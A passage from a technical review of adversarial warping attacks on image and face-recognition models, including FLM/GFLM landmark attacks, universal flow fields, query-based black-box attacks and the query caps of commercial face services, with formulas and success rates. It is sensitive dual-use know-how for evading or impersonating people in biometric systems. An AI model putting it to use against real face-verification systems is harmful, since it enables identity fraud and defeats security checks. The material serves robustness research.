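An attacker can also do the optimisation before the attack. In *Perturbations Are Not Enough*, Zhao, Le and colleagues (2019) trained two small neural networks to raise a particular classifier's loss across a set of images. The first network takes an image and outputs the six numbers of an affine warp. The second takes the warped image and outputs pixel noise to add to it. After training, attacking a new image takes one forward pass through each network and no gradients from the classifier.

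Zhao and colleagues timed the attack on 100 images and found it as fast as FGSM. Its networks are very small, and on MNIST the one that chooses the warp has about 16,000 weights.

This approach is called amortised optimisation because it does one large computation in advance and reuses the result many times. Zhao and colleagues prove that it can match the best warp and noise for every image, but only if the networks have unlimited capacity. A real network learns patterns that work well on average, so it can produce a poor warp for an image where a separate search would have succeeded. It is also trained to attack one classifier, so an attacker with a different target may have to train it again.

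In tests on small greyscale images of digits and clothing, the learned warp without noise usually lowered accuracy more than stAdv did. But the comparison didn't hold distortion equal. Zhao and colleagues let the numbers in the affine warp change by up to 0.3, which is enough to stretch an image by 30%. On a 28 × 28 image, that stretch moves content at the edge by about 4 pixels. So the result doesn't show that one forward pass can produce a warp as subtle as stAdv's.

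*Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned warp to train an image-segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to an object. In one pass, a deformation network predicts a displacement for every pixel, up to a fixed limit. The same displacements warp the correct mask, so the object's outline still matches the image.

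Zhou and colleagues train the segmentation model and the deformation network together, using a gradient reversal layer. The layer does nothing on the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient on the backward pass, so a single backward pass trains the segmentation model to reduce its errors and the deformation network to increase them. An approach based on PGD would need several steps per image before each model update.

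Zhou and colleagues use these warps only in training and report no attack success rate, so their experiment gives little evidence of how strong the warps are as attacks. They measured how well the trained model segmented images from 23 unfamiliar data sets. The average score was 79.9 out of 100 without attacks in training, 80.4 with the learned deformation alone and 80.8 with random noise. Combining the deformation with learned changes to colour raised it to 81.6.

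### Reusing one warp for every image

A universal attack applies the same change to every image. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, trained a network to produce one flow field and one pattern of pixel noise from random input. The attacker can then discard the network and reuse its output. Altering each new image requires only bilinear sampling with the flow field and adding the noise.

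Zhang and colleagues control smoothness by rescaling the flow. They first measure its roughness R, an average of how differently neighbouring pixels move, and then shrink or enlarge the whole flow f₀ to reach a chosen value τ:

f = τ · f₀ / R(f₀)

Halving every displacement halves the roughness R, so dividing all the displacements once by the same number is enough to meet the limit τ. But R is an average, so some neighbouring displacements can still differ by much more than τ.

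Zhang and colleagues trained the attack on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 50,000 others, targeting four networks. With noise of up to 4% of the pixel range and no warp, the attack changed the prediction on 90.6% to 97.1% of the photographs, depending on the network. Adding a warp with τ at 0.1 raised this to between 97.8% and 99.2%, a gain of 1.4 to 7.2 percentage points, so noise alone accounted for most of the attack's success. The main results tables don't include a success rate for the warp by itself.

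A universal warp can't adapt to where the edges are in each photograph, so it will often move flat areas, where movement has little effect. It can also look worse on some images. Zhang and colleagues found that straight lines visibly curved once τ was above 0.1, while larger warps were hard to see in other pictures. A separate search for each image could avoid bending the lines.

The success rate also depends heavily on the target network. When Zhang and colleagues tested flows and noise made for one network on the three others, the success rate ranged from 32% to 94%.

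### How many images does it take to break even?

Advance training saves time only if the attacker reuses the result often enough. The break-even number of images is:

N = C / (t − t′)

C is the training time, t is the time per image of the attack being replaced, and t′ is the time per image after training. If training takes an hour and saves one second per image, the time saved equals the training time after 3,600 images.

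Zhou and colleagues trained their system for about 6 hours on eight NVIDIA A40 cards, which equals 48 GPU-hours, or 172,800 seconds on a single card. The table uses this as the training time and treats t′ as zero. For the gradient attacks, it uses an assumed 45 milliseconds per step, as in the landmark timings.

| Attack replaced | Seconds per image | Images to break even |
|---|---|---|
| stAdv | 27.2 | 6,400 |
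| Flow attack with 20 gradient steps | 0.9 | 192,000 |
| ADef with 4 gradient steps | 0.18 | 960,000 |

These figures are rough because the timings come from different graphics cards and tasks. The 48 GPU-hours also include training part of the segmentation model, which an attacker wouldn't need. On the other hand, processing images in batches would make the gradient attacks faster and raise the break-even numbers.

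The ratio between the rows depends less on these assumptions. A network that replaces stAdv makes up for its training time 150 times sooner than one that replaces ADef, because ADef is already so fast. An attacker with a few thousand images would have had good reason to train a network when stAdv was the only alternative, but much less reason once ADef was available.

Counting gradient evaluations lets us compare methods run on different hardware. Zhao and colleagues set aside 10,000 of 60,000 images and trained on the other 50,000 for 100 iterations. If each iteration was a full pass over those 50,000 images, training took about 5 million gradient evaluations. A flow attack with 20 steps could attack 250,000 images with the same number of evaluations, several times as many images as MNIST contains.

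A universal attack can take less computation to prepare because it needs fewer training images. Trained on one photograph for each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, the strongest combination of warp and noise fooled GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, on more than 95% of the test images. Even 100 passes over those photographs would take 100,000 gradient evaluations, as many as a 20-step attack on 5,000 images.

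## How did moving a few facial landmarks cut the cost?

Fast landmark manipulation (FLM) reduced the computation needed to warp a face by letting the attacker choose where 68 landmarks go and using a formula to calculate the rest of the warp. Dabouei and colleagues found that it needed only 2.8 steps per face on average. Much of the saving probably comes from the formula, which makes the warp smooth, whereas stAdv has to search for a smooth warp. The smaller number of variables explains less of the saving, because FLM needed more steps when it could move only some of the landmarks.

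### How the attack moves a face

FLM starts with a landmark detector from dlib, a software library, which finds 68 points along the jaw, eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth. Each point i has a displacement (Δuᵢ, Δvᵢ), initially zero, and the attack tries to raise this objective:

L = J − λ · (1/68) · Σᵢ (Δuᵢ² + Δvᵢ²)

J is the cross-entropy loss for the correct identity. The second term penalises large movements, and Dabouei and colleagues set its weight λ to 100. At each step, the attack computes the gradient of L and moves every landmark coordinate by a fixed amount ε, in the direction given by the gradient's sign:

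f ← f + ε · sign(∇L)

Here f is the full list of 136 displacements. This is FGSM's rule, repeated and applied to positions instead of brightness.

Landmark coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the image, so a displacement of 0.05 is 4 pixels on a face image 160 pixels wide. If every landmark moved 4 pixels both sideways and vertically, the penalty would be 100 × (0.0025 + 0.0025) = 0.5. Lowering the correct identity's probability from 99% to 1% raises J by about 4.6, so a 4-pixel move that did this would raise J by far more than the penalty. At 12 pixels, the penalty would be 4.5, canceling nearly all of the gain.

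The penalty has no effect on the first step, because its slope is zero while the landmarks are in their original places. Attacks took 2.8 steps per face, so the penalty can have influenced only the last one or two steps of a typical attack. It also treats each coordinate separately, unlike stAdv's penalty, which ties each pixel's movement to that of its neighbours.

### How a thin-plate spline fills in the rest

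FLM uses a thin-plate spline to calculate how the pixels between the landmarks should move. Bookstein (1989), in *Principal Warps*, used these splines to describe differences in biological shape. He pictured a thin steel sheet pinned at a few points to fixed heights above or below a table. Between the pins, the sheet takes the shape with the least bending energy. If each pin's height represents how far a landmark moves horizontally, the sheet's height at any other point gives the horizontal movement of the pixel there. A second sheet does the same for vertical movement.

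The new horizontal position of a point (u, v) is:

h(u, v) = a₁ + a₂u + a₃v + Σᵢ wᵢ · U(rᵢ), with U(r) = r² · ln r²

Here rᵢ is the distance from the point to landmark i. The first three terms form an affine warp, which doesn't bend the sheet, and the sum adds bending around the landmarks.

One of Bookstein's examples has four landmarks at the corners of a square, each one unit from the centre. The top and bottom corners move down by 0.25, and the left and right corners move up by 0.25. The weights are −0.0902 for the first pair and 0.0902 for the second. With these weights, the centre doesn't move, and a point halfway between the centre and the top corner moves down by 0.083. The movement fades gradually with distance from the corner, although the attacker specifies only four points.

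Finding the weights means solving 71 linear equations with 71 unknowns for each direction. Of these, 68 put the landmarks in their new places, and three stop the bending terms from growing without limit far from the face. Both directions share the same matrix, and solving the equations from scratch takes roughly 240,000 arithmetic operations. Applying the result takes more work, because it requires the distance from each of the 25,600 pixels in a 160 × 160 image to each of the 68 landmarks, or about 1.7 million distances. A pass through a face-recognition network takes on the order of a billion operations, so both steps add comparatively little computation.

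The attack also needs a gradient for each landmark. Jaderberg and colleagues point out that gradients can pass through any warp whose output changes smoothly with its parameters, including thin-plate splines. A landmark's gradient is the sum of the gradients of all the pixels it moves, weighted by how far it moves each one. A pixel in a flat patch of cheek adds nothing to that sum, but the spline still moves it. In stAdv, only the smoothness penalty can move such a pixel.

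For any set of landmark positions, FLM finds the warp with the least bending by solving equations outside the network. It uses network passes only to decide where the landmarks should go.

The least-bent warp can still look bad. Bookstein notes that bending takes much more energy when neighbouring points move differently than when distant ones do, and that a spline can fold over itself. He didn't expect folds in realistic biological data, but an attack isn't limited to realistic movements. Two neighbouring landmarks on an eyelid can move towards each other by ε at every step, and the spline then squeezes the skin between them. Dabouei and colleagues acknowledge that repeated steps can severely distort the face, so they developed a second version.

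### Does the model's confidence change in a straight line?

Dabouei and colleagues explain the small number of steps by saying that the model's predictions are "highly linear" around the true landmark positions. If so, the gradient at the start would remain a good guide for the whole attack. They tested this by changing eight facial measurements one at a time:

- the horizontal distance between the eyes and eyebrows on either side
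- the vertical position of the eyes and eyebrows
- the horizontal positions of the nose and of the mouth
- the sizes of the jaw, mouth, nose and eyes

They did this for the correctly classified faces in CASIA-WebFace and averaged the probability of the correct identity over all the people in the set. For each measurement, the average was highest near the true value and fell as the measurement moved away from it.

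This shows that the model uses the geometry of the face, but it doesn't show that the response is linear for any one face. Suppose the model stays fully confident about each face until the nose is widened past some threshold, then drops to zero confidence, and these thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 20% across faces. At 10% widening, confidence has dropped to zero for half of the faces, so the average is 50%. At 15%, the average is 25%. The average falls in a straight line, although confidence doesn't fall that way for any single face. A gradient attack on any of these faces would find a slope of zero until the drop.

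A peak at the true value also fits poorly with the claim, because the slope at the top of a smooth peak is zero, so the gradient there gives no direction. The attack works only if individual faces are off their peaks or the peaks are sharp, and an average can hide both. The choice of faces also makes a peak near the true value more likely, because the model had trained on these photographs and the researchers kept only those it classified correctly. Each test also changed only one measurement, while the attack moves 136 coordinates together.

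A few steps in the gradient's direction fooled the model on 99.86% of faces, so the gradient was good enough to guide the attack on nearly all of them. But the number of steps depends on the step size, ε, and Dabouei and colleagues don't report ε or how far the landmarks ended up moving. Halving ε could double the number of steps without changing the final image.

They also didn't try moving the landmarks the same distance in random directions, which would show how much the gradient contributed. Linearity would be easy to test on each face. If the response is close to linear, one large step should work about as well as three small steps, with the attack recalculating the direction each time.

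### Moving whole features instead of single points

The grouped version, GFLM, keeps each feature's shape. It divides the landmarks into five regions: the jaw (17 points), each eye with its eyebrow (11 points each), the nose (9) and the mouth (20). At each step, it computes free displacements as FLM does, then replaces them with the closest movement that only shifts and resizes each region. In one direction, for landmarks at positions pⱼ with average p̄ and free displacements fⱼ, the best scale α and new centre β are:

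α = Σⱼ (pⱼ − p̄)(pⱼ + fⱼ) / Σⱼ (pⱼ − p̄)²

β = p̄ + average of fⱼ

The scale α and shift β are least-squares solutions, so computing them takes a few sums and no search. Suppose three points on a mouth are at −1, 0 and 1, and the gradient step would move only the left one, by 0.3 to the right. Then α is 0.85 and β is 0.1, so the points move to −0.75, 0.1 and 0.95. The whole mouth becomes 15% narrower and shifts slightly to the right, instead of only the left corner moving.

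Each region has two scales and two shifts, for 20 numbers in all. Dabouei and colleagues reduce this further by giving both eyes the same scale and vertical position. They don't allow rotation, because a face with a tilted nose or mouth would look unnatural.

GFLM discards any part of a step that doesn't fit this pattern. If the free displacements for the same three points were 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1, the best scale and shift would be 1 and 0, so the mouth wouldn't move, even though each point had a useful direction to move in. This helps explain why GFLM needed 5.2 steps on average, compared with FLM's 2.8, despite having far fewer variables.

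GFLM has no displacement penalty, so it can move features further than FLM as long as it keeps their shape. Dabouei and colleagues show examples where GFLM's faces look more natural than FLM's, but they didn't measure distortion or ask people to compare the results. The formulas guarantee that an eye stays eye-shaped, but it can still end up the wrong size or in the wrong place for that person.

### Which parts of the face mattered

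Both attacks almost always worked when they could move the whole face. Limiting them to one region lowered their success, sometimes sharply. The table lists eyebrows and eyes separately, as in this experiment.

| Landmarks moved | Number of landmarks | FLM success | GFLM success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68 | 99.86% | 99.96% |
| Nose | 9 | 82.50% | 89.37% |
| Eyebrows | 10 | 61.92% | 79.45% |
| Eyes | 12 | 55.59% | 83.06% |
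| Mouth | 20 | 49.27% | 77.13% |
| Jaw | 17 | 12.54% | 49.26% |

FLM succeeded most often when it moved the nose landmarks, even though the nose has the fewest. It did much worse with the mouth, which has more than twice as many, so the position of the landmarks evidently matters more than their number. Because the nose is in the middle of the face, moving its landmarks also displaces parts of the eyes, cheeks and mouth through the spline. The success rate for the nose therefore doesn't only measure how much the model relies on the nose.

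GFLM did better than FLM in every region, but this doesn't show that grouping makes an attack stronger. Dabouei and colleagues also removed the displacement penalty, which may account for much of the improvement. The relative difference was largest for the jaw, where GFLM took an average of 37.6 steps and FLM took 8.7, so GFLM could move the points further.

The averages for single regions almost certainly exclude failed attacks. When FLM moved only the jaw, the correct identity's average final probability was 0.018. Yet the attack failed on 87% of faces, meaning the correct identity still had the highest probability, so an average of 0.018 would be nearly impossible if those faces were included. The average step count and running time for this attack therefore probably cover only the 13% of faces on which it worked. Excluding failures makes little difference to the whole-face averages, because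 almost every whole-face attack succeeded.

Successful FLM attacks took between 8.7 and 11.5 steps when they could move only one region, at least three times as many as when they could move all 68 points. With fewer points, an attacker has fewer ways to raise the loss, and each point has to move further. The small number of variables therefore doesn't explain why the landmark attacks are fast.

### From naming a person to matching two photos

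Dabouei and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker and a model that chooses from a closed list of 10,575 people. Deployed systems generally compare two photographs instead, because operators need to add people without retraining the model. The network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called features, and the system measures how similar the two lists are, often with cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. If the score is above a threshold, the system accepts the photographs as showing the same person.

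A warp can change the top name on a closed list without defeating a matcher that compares the features of two photographs. If a model gives one person a logit of 9.0 and another 8.9, a tiny change can reverse their order, but the photograph's features may still be very close to those of the first person's other photographs. To evade the matcher, the attack has to push the similarity below the threshold.

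Deb, Zhang and Jain (2019), in *AdvFaces*, tested GFLM against five matchers, two of them commercial. They used LFW, a standard set of face photographs, and kept the 1,680 people with at least two images. Because GFLM needs a fixed list of identities, they trained a classifier on LFW and attacked it, then checked whether the warped faces still matched the same people's enrolled photographs. They set each matcher's threshold to wrongly accept 0.1% of pairs of different people. The table shows how often each attack prevented a match.

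| Matcher | GFLM | PGD | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 23.34% | 99.70% | 99.96% |
| SphereFace | 29.49% | 99.34% | 98.71% |
| ArcFace | 3.43% | 33.25% | 35.30% |
| Commercial A | 8.89% | 18.74% | 32.48% |
| Commercial B | 5.05% | 1.49% | 18.75% |

GFLM's success rate fell from nearly 100% on a closed list to between 3% and 29% against matchers. Even these figures may be slightly too high, because a matcher sometimes rejects two unaltered photographs of the same person.

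Deb and colleagues' test doesn't establish their conclusion that modern matchers are robust to geometric deformation, because GFLM was designed to change a label, not to lower a similarity score. A fairer test would use the matcher's similarity score as the landmark attack's loss. The pixel attacks also changed the images far more by one common measure, structural similarity. On this score, where 1 means identical, GFLM's faces averaged 0.82, PGD's 0.29 and FGSM's 0.25. Because the score compares images at fixed positions, it tends to penalise even small shifts, so GFLM's distortion may look less severe to a person than 0.82 suggests.

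The test also timed all three attacks on the same graphics card. The two pixel attacks, FGSM and PGD, took 0.03 and 11.74 seconds per image, while GFLM, the geometric attack, took 3.22. GFLM was about 100 times slower than FGSM but nearly four times faster than PGD. It was also 13 times slower than in the original experiment, a difference that Deb and colleagues don't explain.

The choice of threshold can decide whether an attack counts as a success. In *AdvBiom*, which repeats the results in the table, Deb, Mistry and Parthe (2023) show one photograph warped by GFLM that has an ArcFace similarity of 0.33 to the original. They present this as a successful evasion because it is below a threshold of 0.36. But their main experiments use a threshold of 0.28 for ArcFace, at which the two faces would still match.

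### Evasion, impersonation and real faces

FLM and GFLM accept any wrong identity, so their published results cover only evasion. Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020) note in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* that such attacks are easier because they have more ways to succeed. For example, the pixel-noise attack in Deb, Zhang and Jain's *AdvFaces* evaded ArcFace in 64.53% of comparisons but achieved impersonation in only 24.30%.

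*Robust Facial Landmark Detection via Aggregation on Geometrically Manipulated Faces* (2020) uses a landmark attack, adapted from the sign-gradient method, to warp one face into several versions that a recognition model identifies as different people. These versions provide varied training images for a landmark detector. Producing several wrong identifications is still easier than making the model identify the face as one particular person, who may have a very differently shaped face.

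Both landmark attacks also alter an image file. Glasses or make-up can change the colours recorded, but a person can't move the corners of their eyes by a few pixels before standing in front of a camera, so an attacker would need a way to submit or replace a digital photograph. This might be possible when people enrol with their own photograph.

### What face alignment would undo

Most recognition systems align a face before analyzing it, which could reverse part of the warp. In the tests by Deb and colleagues, a detector found the two eyes, the nose and the two mouth corners. The software then rotated, resized and shifted the whole image to bring these points into standard positions.

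That correction has four variables: one angle, one scale and two shifts. A landmark attack has 136, so alignment can cancel little more than the part of the warp that rotates, resizes or shifts the whole face. If the attack narrows the nose without moving its tip, the five points stay where they were and alignment doesn't undo the narrowing. If it moves the mouth corners, alignment adjusts the whole face slightly to compensate, which spreads the error over the other features.

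Stronger alignment would undo more of the attack, but it can also harm recognition. In *Balanced Alignment for Face Recognition*, Wei, Lu and Wei (2020) compared five alignment methods on a network trained with VGGFace2, a large collection of face photographs. The methods ranged from an affine warp that fits five landmarks to a thin-plate spline that moves a dense set of landmarks exactly onto those of an average frontal face. As alignment became stronger, accuracy on MegaFace, a difficult recognition test, rose and then fell. The affine warp helped by removing differences in pose. The strongest method also removed differences in the shape of the eyes and the outline of the face, which the network needs to tell people apart.

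If the detector could still find the attacked landmarks, the full spline would return them to the same template positions as before the attack. The pixels in between would end up only close to their usual places, because reversing the landmark positions of a thin-plate spline doesn't exactly reverse the whole warp. Such a system would resist landmark attacks by discarding most of the geometry they change, but it would be less accurate on everyone else's photographs.

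Wei and colleagues found that aligning a network's internal feature maps after the first stage of processing worked better than aligning the photograph. They suggest that the maps already encode local shape by then, so warping them does less damage. Alignment at that stage would probably also do less to reverse an attack, because the maps would already encode the altered shapes. Wei and colleagues didn't test any attacks, and Dabouei and colleagues don't mention realigning the warped faces before classifying them, so it is unknown how much alignment would lower the success of FLM or GFLM.

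### When a few control points need many passes

SRAW, the attack on radar images by Zhang and colleagues, has far fewer variables than FLM but probably needs more passes. It divides the image into a 3 × 3 grid and moves one control point at the centre of each cell, so its spline needs only 12 equations for each direction. The point in the central cell, which contains the vehicle, can move only slightly. The eight surrounding points can move further because radar-recognition networks rely heavily on the background.

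Zhang and colleagues warn that the gradient from a single pass can be noisy and point in a poor direction. They attribute this to the complicated relationship between control points and pixels and to the small number of variables. At each step, SRAW therefore averages the gradients from N differently warped versions of the image:

ḡ = (1/N) · Σⱼ gⱼ

It then adds momentum, which carries part of the previous direction m into the next step, and moves the control points ξ:

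m ← μ · m + ḡ / ‖ḡ‖

ξ ← Π(ξ + α · m)

The constant μ sets how much of the old direction remains, α is the step size, and Π moves any point that has passed its limit back within it. Movement builds up when successive gradients point the same way, while gradients in opposite directions largely cancel.

Each SRAW step takes N gradient evaluations, one per warp, rather than a single evaluation. Ten steps with ten warps each would take 100 evaluations, compared with an average of 2.8 for FLM, even though SRAW has 18 variables and FLM has 136. The step and warp counts here are only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues don't publish theirs.

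FLM may be able to do without averaging because of where its points lie. Facial landmarks sit on the edges of the eyes, nose and lips, where a small movement changes many pixel values in a way that affects the model's output. SRAW's points lie on a regular grid, whatever the picture contains, and each one moves a large area of grainy radar background. The effects of those pixel changes can partly cancel, as they do when an attack rotates a whole photograph. No experiment has tested this explanation, though one could do so by placing a regular grid over faces.

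In white-box tests on eight networks, SRAW succeeded on an average of 78.62% of images, ranging from 70.59% to 85.94%. PGD averaged 72.95%, so these networks were also hard to fool with pixel changes, at least within the test's budgets. SRAW's warps survived JPEG compression much better than PGD's pixel changes did. On one network, compression lowered SRAW's success only from 81.73% to 78.60%, while PGD's fell from 79.13% to 46.24%. Zhang and colleagues didn't report results without averaging or momentum, so it isn't clear how many of the extra passes the attack needs.

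## What does speed mean when the attacker can only query the system?

When an attacker can't see inside a model, the length of an attack depends mainly on the number of queries, and the computing time between them hardly matters. At one query per second, 10,000 queries take about 2.8 hours and ten queries take ten seconds. In attacks with full access to a face-recognition model, the landmark attack FLM took 27 seconds less per face than stAdv. Saving that much computing time would shorten a 10,000-query attack at one query per second by about 0.3%.

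Commercial face services also cap how many requests a customer can send. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) lists the caps of three providers, and the table converts each cap into the shortest time for 10,000 queries.

| Service | Cap | Time for 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Face, free | 20 per minute | 8.3 hours |
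| Face++, basic commercial plan | about 3 per second | 56 minutes |
| Azure Face, paid | 10 per second | 17 minutes |
| Amazon Rekognition, image analysis | 25 to 100 per second | 2 to 7 minutes |

These caps slow an attack on one face but don't prevent it. Price is also a weak obstacle, since 10,000 queries at an assumed tenth of a cent each would cost $10. The bigger risk for the attacker is that the operator notices thousands of nearly identical images.

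The number of queries an attack needs depends on what the system returns. If it returns a score, such as the similarity between two faces, the attacker can tell whether a small change helped. A bare label or an accept/reject decision usually stays the same after a small change, so it reveals less. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) write in *Blacklight* that producing one adversarial example takes between a thousand and a million queries.

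### Two ways to work without gradients

An attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and seeing how the score moves. Changing one pixel value at a time would take 268,203 queries for a single gradient on a 299 × 299 colour image, or about three days at one per second. Practical attacks change all the values at once in several random directions, then average the directions according to how well each one worked:

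g ≈ (1/n) · Σₖ L̂ₖ · εₖ

Here εₖ is a random change and L̂ₖ is the loss it produced, rescaled so that the n losses average zero. Suppose an attacker adjusting two displacements tries the changes (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1) and gets rescaled losses of 1 and −1. The estimate is (0.75, −0.25), so the next step increases the first displacement and reduces the second.

If the system returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that the system already mislabels and move it towards the original. Each query tests the midpoint of the interval in which the label changes and halves that interval, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of the starting distance. The attacker then has to find a direction along the boundary between the labels that leads closer to the original, which takes many more queries.

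The other approach is to prepare the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target. Li and colleagues consider this less effective than querying the target, especially when the attacker wants a large model to output a particular wrong label. Training a substitute can also be expensive and requires suitable data, but an attacker can often download a face recognition model instead.

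Computation time matters again when the attacker uses a substitute model, because the attacker can run stAdv or FLM on it with full access to gradients. But the attack runs on the attacker's own computer, where there are no request limits and no one is watching.

### STBA, a warp with a query limit

*STBA* (Liu, Lam and colleagues, 2024) estimates a flow field from a model's scores. It first separates the image into a blurred version and the fine detail the blur removes. It warps only the fine detail, then adds the blurred version back. Each step uses ten queries to estimate a direction and one more to check the result.

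With a limit of 1,000 queries, STBA fooled a standard network, VGG-19, on more than 99% of images from each of four data sets.

| Data set | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 142 | 111 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.6% | 133 | 89 |
| STL-10 | 99.1% | 242 | 190 |
| ImageNet | 99.5% | 205 | 169 |

At one query per second, the ImageNet median is just under three minutes.

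Liu and colleagues also compared STBA with pixel attacks. The next table uses the CIFAR-10 results because several results for the other attacks are identical on STL-10 and ImageNet, which suggests a copying error. Each figure is an average over four models. The "robust" models had adversarial training against pixel changes.

| Attack | Standard models, 1,000 queries | Robust models, 1,000 queries | Robust models, 10,000 queries |
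|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 96.5% | 17.1% | 25.5% |
| AdvFlow | 69.8% | 40.8% | 62.5% |
| ASH | 97.6% | 32.7% | 32.9% |
| NPAttack | 93.6% | 10.3% | 25.1% |
| DifAttack | 98.2% | 26.0% | 51.1% |
| STBA | 99.9% | 71.9% | 96.6% |

STBA's lead on standard models is small, and it doesn't lead on all of them. On one STL-10 model, Square Attack succeeded on 98.4% of images and STBA on 97.1%. STBA's lead on robust models is large partly because those models were trained to resist pixel changes but not warps. Liu and colleagues give mean and median query counts only for STBA, so their tables don't show how many fewer queries it needs than a pixel attack.

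The attacks also had different limits on distortion. Four of the pixel attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, while STBA limited how far pixels could move, which allows larger changes in value at sharp edges. On ImageNet, however, STBA's images were closest to the originals on six of nine quality scores, including one based on average pixel differences, and AdvFlow's were closest on the other three. So STBA's success doesn't seem to come from altering images more heavily overall.

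### Amora, which queries in advance

In *Amora*, Wang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2019) attacked face recognition by collecting warps that worked and adapting them to new faces. They generated 18,200 images of 182 people with gradually changing smiles and submitted them to the target model. For each image that caused an error or lowered the model's confidence below 0.6, they recorded the warp that had produced the smile. This gave them about 10,000 warps for each of two target models.

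Amora then uses principal component analysis, which finds a set of patterns that can be mixed in different amounts to reproduce the data. It analyses each face together with its warp, so the same amounts describe both. For a new face, it works out the amounts from the photograph and applies them to the warp patterns. This step needs no queries, although the attacker may want to use some to test the warp at several strengths.

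The 18,200 initial queries would take about five hours at one per second. Spread over the 1,141 photographs in one of the tests, that is about 16 queries per photograph. Wang and colleagues don't report how many further queries each face needed. They compared Amora with shuffled and random warps but not with pixel attacks.

The strongest warps fooled each model on about 60% of faces. The weakest fooled the ResNet50 model on 1–2% and the VGG16 model on 34%. The 34% probably overstates the attack's effect, because it didn't change when the warp's strength rose fivefold from a nearly undetectable level. The VGG16 model may have misidentified about a third of the faces without any warp.

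Wang and colleagues also tested whether systems could still match photographs of people they hadn't been trained on. With the threshold set to wrongly accept 0.1% of pairs of different people, the ResNet50 system matched 93.38% of same-person pairs without an attack, 93.37% under the weakest warp and 64.49% under the strongest. So Amora could prevent some matches, but only with warps far stronger than the weakest.

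### Do smoother or simpler warps save queries?

Neither STBA nor Amora shows that making a warp smooth or giving it few variables reduces the number of queries. STBA's flow has 2,048 variables on a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 3,072 for a colour pixel attack. Its objective includes the same kind of smoothness penalty as stAdv. Success stayed high as Liu and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 5 and fell at higher weights, but they don't report how the weight affected the number of queries.

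They did test warping the blurred version of the image instead of the fine detail. Success fell to between 28% and 48%, and the successful attacks needed more queries on average. This fits the weak effect of warps in flat areas, but the test varied the smoothness of the picture, not of the warp.

Mathematically, having fewer variables should help the attacker. If an attacker tests n random directions in a space of d variables, those directions capture on average n/d of the gradient's squared length. Ten directions capture at most about 0.5% for STBA's flow on CIFAR-10, but 7% for the 136 variables of a landmark attack. Measuring each landmark coordinate separately would take about 137 queries per step, or roughly 380 for FLM's average of 2.8 steps. Dabouei and colleagues tested FLM only with full access to the model, so these query counts are calculated rather than measured.

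The saving also depends on whether the smaller space contains a warp that works. It clearly does for rotations and shifts. Ten random tries cut a standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to about 20%, though those movements were large and easy to see.

The most direct evidence that a smaller search helps comes from Kaznacheev and colleagues' printed forehead patch, which isn't a warp. Making the two halves of the patch mirror each other halved the number of variables and raised success against ArcFace from 65.4% to 80.7%. Using greyscale instead of colour raised it from 70.1% to 80.7%. The smaller search may not explain the whole gain, because the simpler patterns might also suit the target better. Testing whether a smaller search helps with warps would require running the same query attack on a dense flow and on a landmark warp, with similar visible distortion.

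### Recent attacks on face systems

Recent face attacks have reduced the number of queries to the system without using warps. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) create a synthetic face that looks like a different person, such as someone of another gender, but that the system accepts as the target. The attack compares the target's photograph with 100 faces chosen in advance and calculates the new face from the scores. It is non-adaptive, meaning that no score affects which comparison comes next.

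The method relies on the same geometry as the gradient estimate. A recognition model represents each face as a direction in a space of d features. If the chosen faces span k dimensions of that space, the attacker can combine them into a direction whose squared cosine similarity to the target averages about k/d. With 512 features and 100 faces, the typical similarity is √(100/512), or about 0.44. Kim and colleagues put the usual threshold for a match at no more than about 0.34, so the constructed face should often pass.

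Against Amazon's face-comparison service, the attack succeeded in 67% to 94% of cases at the default threshold of 0.8, depending on the data and the image generator. At 0.99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement, it succeeded in 0% to 14%. A separate test on celebrity photographs gave higher rates of 92% to 99% at 0.8 and 9% to 41% at 0.99. In that test, transfer from a substitute model alone succeeded in 22% to 63% of cases at the default threshold, so the 100 scores helped considerably.

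Kim and colleagues describe the 100 comparisons as a single query, but a service that counts comparisons would record 100. The attack also needs a one-off calibration that compares the chosen faces with each other, which takes up to 10,000 more comparisons. Without calibration, success at the 0.99 threshold was below 1.5%. At one comparison per second, calibration would take up to 2.8 hours and each target another 100 seconds. Including calibration, the attack would need up to 10,100 comparisons for one target, but an average of no more than 200 per target across 100 targets.

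Kaznacheev and colleagues made their forehead patch without querying the final target. They optimised it with roughly 10,000 to 20,000 queries to a copy of ArcFace, then tested it on FaceNet, which the search hadn't used. Ten people wore the printed patch while walking towards a camera. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames, and FaceNet in 92% to 99%.

In digital tests, covering the forehead with part of another person's face fooled FaceNet 68% of the time, compared with 86% for the optimised patch. Much of the effect may therefore come from covering the forehead, so FaceNet's higher error rate doesn't mean that the patch transferred perfectly. Kaznacheev and colleagues didn't test any commercial systems, and a patch is much easier to see than a small warp.

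*Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (Rosberg, Englund and colleagues, 2026) did include a warp. The paper studies software that replaces a face with a synthetic one to protect the person's privacy. Its figures measure how often the replacement still matches the original person after an attack on the input photograph, so they aren't rates of evasion or impersonation.

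Every attack used 50 gradient steps on a chosen model. The table shows the average match rate across six recognition models, each set to wrongly accept 0.1% of pairs of different people. Without an attack, the average was 0.17%.

| Model used to prepare the attack | Elastic warp | PGD with a limit per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, trained on ImageNet | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| MagFace | 4.3% | 6.1% |
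| AdaFace | 5.6% | 23.7% |
| ElasticFace | 7.0% | 31.2% |

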